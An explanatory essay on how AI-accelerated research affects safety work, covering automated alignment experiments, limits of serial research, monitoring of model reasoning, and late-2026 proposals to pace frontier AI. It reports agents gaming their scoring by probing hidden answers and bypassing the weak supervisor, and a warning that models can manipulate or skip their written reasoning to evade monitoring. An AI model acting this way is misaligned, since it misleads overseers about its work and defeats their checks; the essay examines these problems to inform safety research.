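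Public decisions will probably speed up less than research. Forethought imagines the technological changes of the past century happening while everyone is awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. It also imagines all of history running ten times faster, so that the Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours. Robert Kennedy, one of the real negotiators, later wrote that they would probably have taken a quite different and much riskier course if they had had only 24 hours to decide.

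### AI agents as safety researchers

The hope for a high s rests on alignment research, the work of getting AI systems to do what people intend. *Video and transcript of talk on automating alignment* points out that this research may take a lot of labour in a short time, while people are slow and few. AI could supply the labour. It could also help people judge the results, which is what Christiano originally designed amplification to do.

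In April 2026, Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, tested agents on a small version of one of the hardest alignment problems, supervising an AI smarter than oneself. A weak model stands in for the human supervisor and a stronger model for the smarter AI. The weak model labels training examples and gets many of them wrong. The researcher has to use this flawed supervision to make the strong model as accurate as it would be with correct labels. The score is the share of the performance gap recovered:

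PGR = (P − P_weak) / (P_strong − P_weak)

Here P is the strong model's accuracy after training with the weak model's help, P_weak is the weak model's accuracy, and P_strong is the strong model's accuracy after training with correct labels. If the weak model scored 60% and the strong one could reach 80%, a PGR of 0.23 would mean an accuracy of about 65%, and a PGR of 0.97 would mean just over 79%.

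The models had half a billion and four billion parameters, and the main task was to predict which chatbot replies people prefer. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and scored 0.23. Nine agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 then worked in parallel for five days and scored 0.97. The agents worked a combined 800 hours and cost about $18,000, or $22 an hour.

The comparison gave the agents several advantages. They worked more hours in total and could invent methods, while the people only tuned methods from earlier papers. The agents could also submit solutions for scoring as often as they liked, so part of their 0.97 score may come from fitting the test. People still helped by giving each agent a different rough direction to explore. Without that, the agents soon settled on a few approaches and progressed more slowly.

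Wen and colleagues then tried some of the agents' ideas on other tasks. The best one also worked for checking maths answers and computer code, while a second worked for maths but failed on code. The nearly perfect score on the original small problem has not yet led to a measurable gain on a commercial model. When they tried another leading idea on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system, the score rose by half a point, which is within the noise. They suspect that they drew out the model's own preferences badly, so a better attempt might succeed.

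In an August follow-up, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner had agents work on ten known faults, including deception, flattery and obeying instructions hidden in a document. For every fault, the agents' top method also improved results on a test the agents had never seen. The methods chosen for further testing also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. On seven of the faults, the researchers compared the agents with 28 people experienced in AI safety. The agents' best method beat the best human idea each time, after an average of 6.4 hours. Starting agents from the human ideas didn't improve their results.

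This comparison was uneven too, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. The people had up to eight hours to develop an idea but couldn't test and revise it. The agents' score was the best of roughly 150 attempts, so luck inflated it. Anthropic's *automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* adds that nobody has tested whether the improvements persist after extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks. If they don't, developers would have to repair each model again after that training.

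In both projects, people had already built a test that measured success. Wen and colleagues expect the bottleneck in alignment research to move from having ideas and trying them out to designing such tests. Models may be poor at that work, since METR considered none of the evaluations they designed in its November study useful. Safety research could therefore speed up greatly on problems that people have learned to measure but hardly at all on others.

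### Research that has to happen in order

Wen and colleagues suggest that thousands of parallel agents could, in principle, compress months of human research into hours. This speedup applies only to work that many researchers can do at once. Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, distinguishes parallel research time from serial research time, in which each step depends on what someone understood in the step before. Adding researchers increases parallel time but not serial time. If making AI safe needs more serial time than making it capable, as Soares suspects, adding the same number of AI researchers to both will cause safety work to fall behind.

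AI can shorten serial work by thinking faster, but this doesn't shorten the time spent waiting for experiments. Suppose a safety problem takes ten steps that must be done in order, each with four weeks of thinking and two weeks of waiting for a model to train. People would need 60 weeks. An agent that thinks 50 times faster would need just under 21 weeks, and using a million such agents would not reduce that time.

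Capabilities research also has to wait for training runs, so these delays don't by themselves put safety further behind. But safety researchers also need time with each finished system to find out how it behaves. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), argues that slowing down in 2023 would have made little sense because the models of the time couldn't deceive anyone in a significant way or act coherently in the world. He compares trying to solve alignment with those models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria, and considers current models far more useful for this research.

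If he is right, researchers will learn most from the last systems before the dangerous ones. But a company whose AI development is accelerating would replace those systems soonest. Learning from failures takes time. The Hugging Face break-in happened in July 2026, and METR published an outside investigation in late August. If AI were advancing ten times as fast, it would have made at least eight months of progress, measured at today's pace, between the two.

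### Progress that is hard to check

Researchers can time a training run to confirm that agents made it faster. It is harder to confirm that agents made a model more honest, because a model that scores better on an honesty test may only have learned what the test rewards. The agents doing the research can mislead people in the same way. In Wen and colleagues' experiment, some agents worked out hidden correct answers by changing one prediction at a time and watching whether their score rose. On the coding task, agents ran the programs they were supposed to judge, so they didn't need the weak supervisor.

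None of the researchers had predicted these tricks, and agents found new ones after the environment was patched. The researchers caught the tricks because the problem had a clear right answer and they were looking for cheating. Chen and colleagues cite an argument that automated research is most dangerous on tasks people can't judge well, where an agent's errors would go unnoticed. Many central alignment problems are hard to judge in this way, including finding out what a model knows but doesn't reveal.

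Amplified oversight is supposed to help with these tasks, but the evidence is still thin. Wen and colleagues tuned four methods by hand, one of which trained the strong model to write critiques that would help the weak model judge. None of the four recovered more than 23% of the gap on the main task. That is a poor result, although the weak model, with half a billion parameters, is a much worse judge than a human expert would be. Wen and colleagues hope that a general solution to weak-to-strong supervision would let people hand over research that no automatic test can score.

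One of the main ways to check on agents, monitoring the reasoning that models write out as they work, is getting less reliable. In *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, Kahn (2026) reports a warning from OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, that advanced models can manipulate this reasoning and can complete some complex tasks without writing any. Pachocki expects companies' confidence in their monitoring to limit AI progress more and more. If companies slowed down whenever they lost that confidence, the speed of safety research would limit the speed of AI progress, and m could not be much greater than s.

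Pachocki also argues that the need for defences is the strongest reason to keep training much smarter models quickly. Kahn calls this reasoning circular because the proposed answer to dangerous AI is more powerful AI.

People may also get worse at checking. Chan and colleagues warn that as people do less of the research, they could lose the opportunity and expertise to notice problems, while misaligned systems could corrupt the development of their successors. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan is less worried about the near future. He expects people to keep the work that is too hard to specify as a task, and thinks the resulting bottleneck is essential for staying in control. He agrees that a fully closed loop, in which AI develops AI with nobody in between, could destroy that control, and thinks such a loop is a better target for regulation than superintelligence.

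### Which preparations can wait for AI

Leaving a problem to future AI makes sense if most of the work is thinking and the AI will be able to help before the harm occurs. Forethought argues that several problems don't meet these conditions, because some will arise before anyone has a superintelligence that can be trusted, and some solutions are possible only if people begin before progress accelerates.

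Chan and colleagues compare computer security with biology. In computer security, attackers and defenders can both work at the speed of AI, though organisations may still be slow to act on what their defenders find. In biology, AI could help design a virus and a vaccine equally quickly, but the virus then copies itself, while people have to manufacture the vaccine, distribute it and inject each person.

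| Preparation | What AI could speed up | What would still take time |
|---|---|---|
| Securing software | Finding and repairing flaws | Getting organisations to install the repairs |
| Protecting people from engineered viruses | Designing vaccines | Making, distributing and giving them |
| Limiting how governments use AI | Drafting rules and detecting violations | Passing laws and building institutions |
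| Sharing power after AI surpasses people | Working out possible terms | Reaching agreement before anyone has a decisive lead |
| Deciding what rights digital minds should have | Developing the arguments | Public debate and legislation |

The case for starting early is strongest for power-sharing agreements. As long as no company or country knows who will be ahead, each has a reason to accept limits on the eventual winner. Once one of them has a decisive lead, it has much less reason to agree, even if a superintelligent adviser could then draft a better treaty.

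Some early work would help institutions move faster later. Forethought suggests removing the bureaucratic obstacles that keep governments from using advanced AI, and building AI tools for negotiation and collective decisions before anyone urgently needs them. Chan and colleagues want governments to write emergency plans for extremely fast AI progress and test safe ways of using AI in policymaking. A government that had done this might make decisions in days that now take months, though it would still have to wait for elections and court cases.

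Chan and colleagues note that people could also have more time than the speed of AI research suggests if AI's other abilities lag behind or if developing new weapons requires slow experiments. These delays would help less with threats that exist only in software.

### Slowing down in November 2026

Another way to protect thinking time is to slow AI progress. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), asking the US government to support international work on tools for controlling the pace of automated AI development. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that companies might have to slow down to give society time to "harden" against new capabilities, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). In September, Amodei wrote that even an extra year or two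 could greatly reduce the risk if companies spent it on alignment.

On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve its security and alignment. The company is also moving more than 100 technical employees from advancing capabilities to alignment and related work (Rojas, 2026, *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*). Amodei called the delay very substantial in a race where the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*).

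Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, reports that in the AI Futures Project's model, the training delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though he thinks the model slightly underestimates the effect.

The figure is so small because Anthropic has not stopped its research. Its staff and agents can keep looking for better methods with the models they already have, and the January run can use whatever they find. A rough calculation, separate from the group's model, gives a similar answer. If a new model would make research g times faster and arrives D days late, the company loses about

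D × (1 − 1/g)

days. If the model would have made research 6% faster, receiving it 42 days late costs a little over two days. If it would have made research 50% faster, the same delay costs two weeks. The calculation assumes that no dangerous ability depends on finishing this particular run. If one did, it could arrive nearly six weeks late.

Anthropic's other measure, which it calls an experiment, was a waiting period. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, the company will not use it for research aimed at improving the capabilities of future models. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei proposes a legal waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days, which an agency could lengthen.

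A repeated wait has more effect than a single delay because it applies to every new model. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) used the AI Futures Project's model to estimate how much such a wait would delay superintelligence. The table combines their results with Lifland's median estimates for earlier milestones.

| Waiting period | Delay to a superhuman AI researcher | Delay to AI that can do nearly all white-collar work | Delay to superintelligence |
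|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months | 126 days (for a 60-day wait) |

Gould and Bostock explain that research continues with the best model already in use, which is only slightly behind the new one. In the figures for the longer wait, Lifland also generously assumes that the wait starts in January 2027 and covers every small model improvement. A company that could make many minor updates without triggering the rule would lose less time.

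A delay of 126 days is far shorter than the year or two Amodei hoped for, but it would give a hundred unaided safety researchers about 35 more person-years. In the earlier example with a rising multiplier, the same researchers had only about ten person-years during the last human-paced year before superintelligence. The delay would therefore be valuable if it came late, when the most informative systems existed. Anthropic's commitment also restricts only capabilities research, so its safety researchers could use each new model two weeks before their capabilities colleagues.

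Critics wanted a much larger slowdown. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, had compared Amodei's September plan to driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon and slowing from 90 km/h to 50. After reading the November essay, he changed the slower speed from 50 km/h to 85.

### Agreed limits on capability

Also on 30 November, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. As The Next Web reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, companies would have to show that they had adequate safeguards before passing each limit. Unlike a waiting period of fixed length, this delay would last until the safeguards were ready, so it could be much longer.

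The limits need a measure of capability. Pachocki suggested perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text:

Perplexity = exp(−(1/N) Σ log pᵢ)

N is the number of words or word fragments in the text, and pᵢ is the probability the model gave to the one that actually came next. A model with a perplexity of 8 is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing between eight equally likely words.

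Anthropic has since shared perplexity figures for its own models. In *Exploring Perplexity and How to Pace the Frontier*, Mowshowitz (2026) considers perplexity promising if companies use it as one of several measures. Jared Kaplan of Anthropic objected that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and that using it would push companies towards more reinforcement learning. This is a serious weakness, because reinforcement learning has greatly improved models' reasoning without requiring them to predict ordinary text any better.

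Lifland prefers to limit the computing power that companies use for AI research. The science of risk assessment is undeveloped, so people will dispute judgements about whether a model's safeguards are adequate. A cap on computing power would also directly slow the search for better methods, unlike the delay to Anthropic's training run.

None of these measures does much if competitors carry on. Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced* reports that, according to Anthropic, a pause would hold only if all the leading companies took part and credibly showed that they had slowed down. Amodei notes that some kinds of coordination between companies are legally difficult without government support.

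Amodei and Lifland also disagree about how much time safety research needs. Amodei thinks a complete pause is neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slower progress, far longer than the US lead over China, and so would probably require an international agreement. He wants companies to pause AI research as soon as possible while governments try to negotiate one. According to Mowshowitz, Christiano now also wants a pause until alignment and security are much better.
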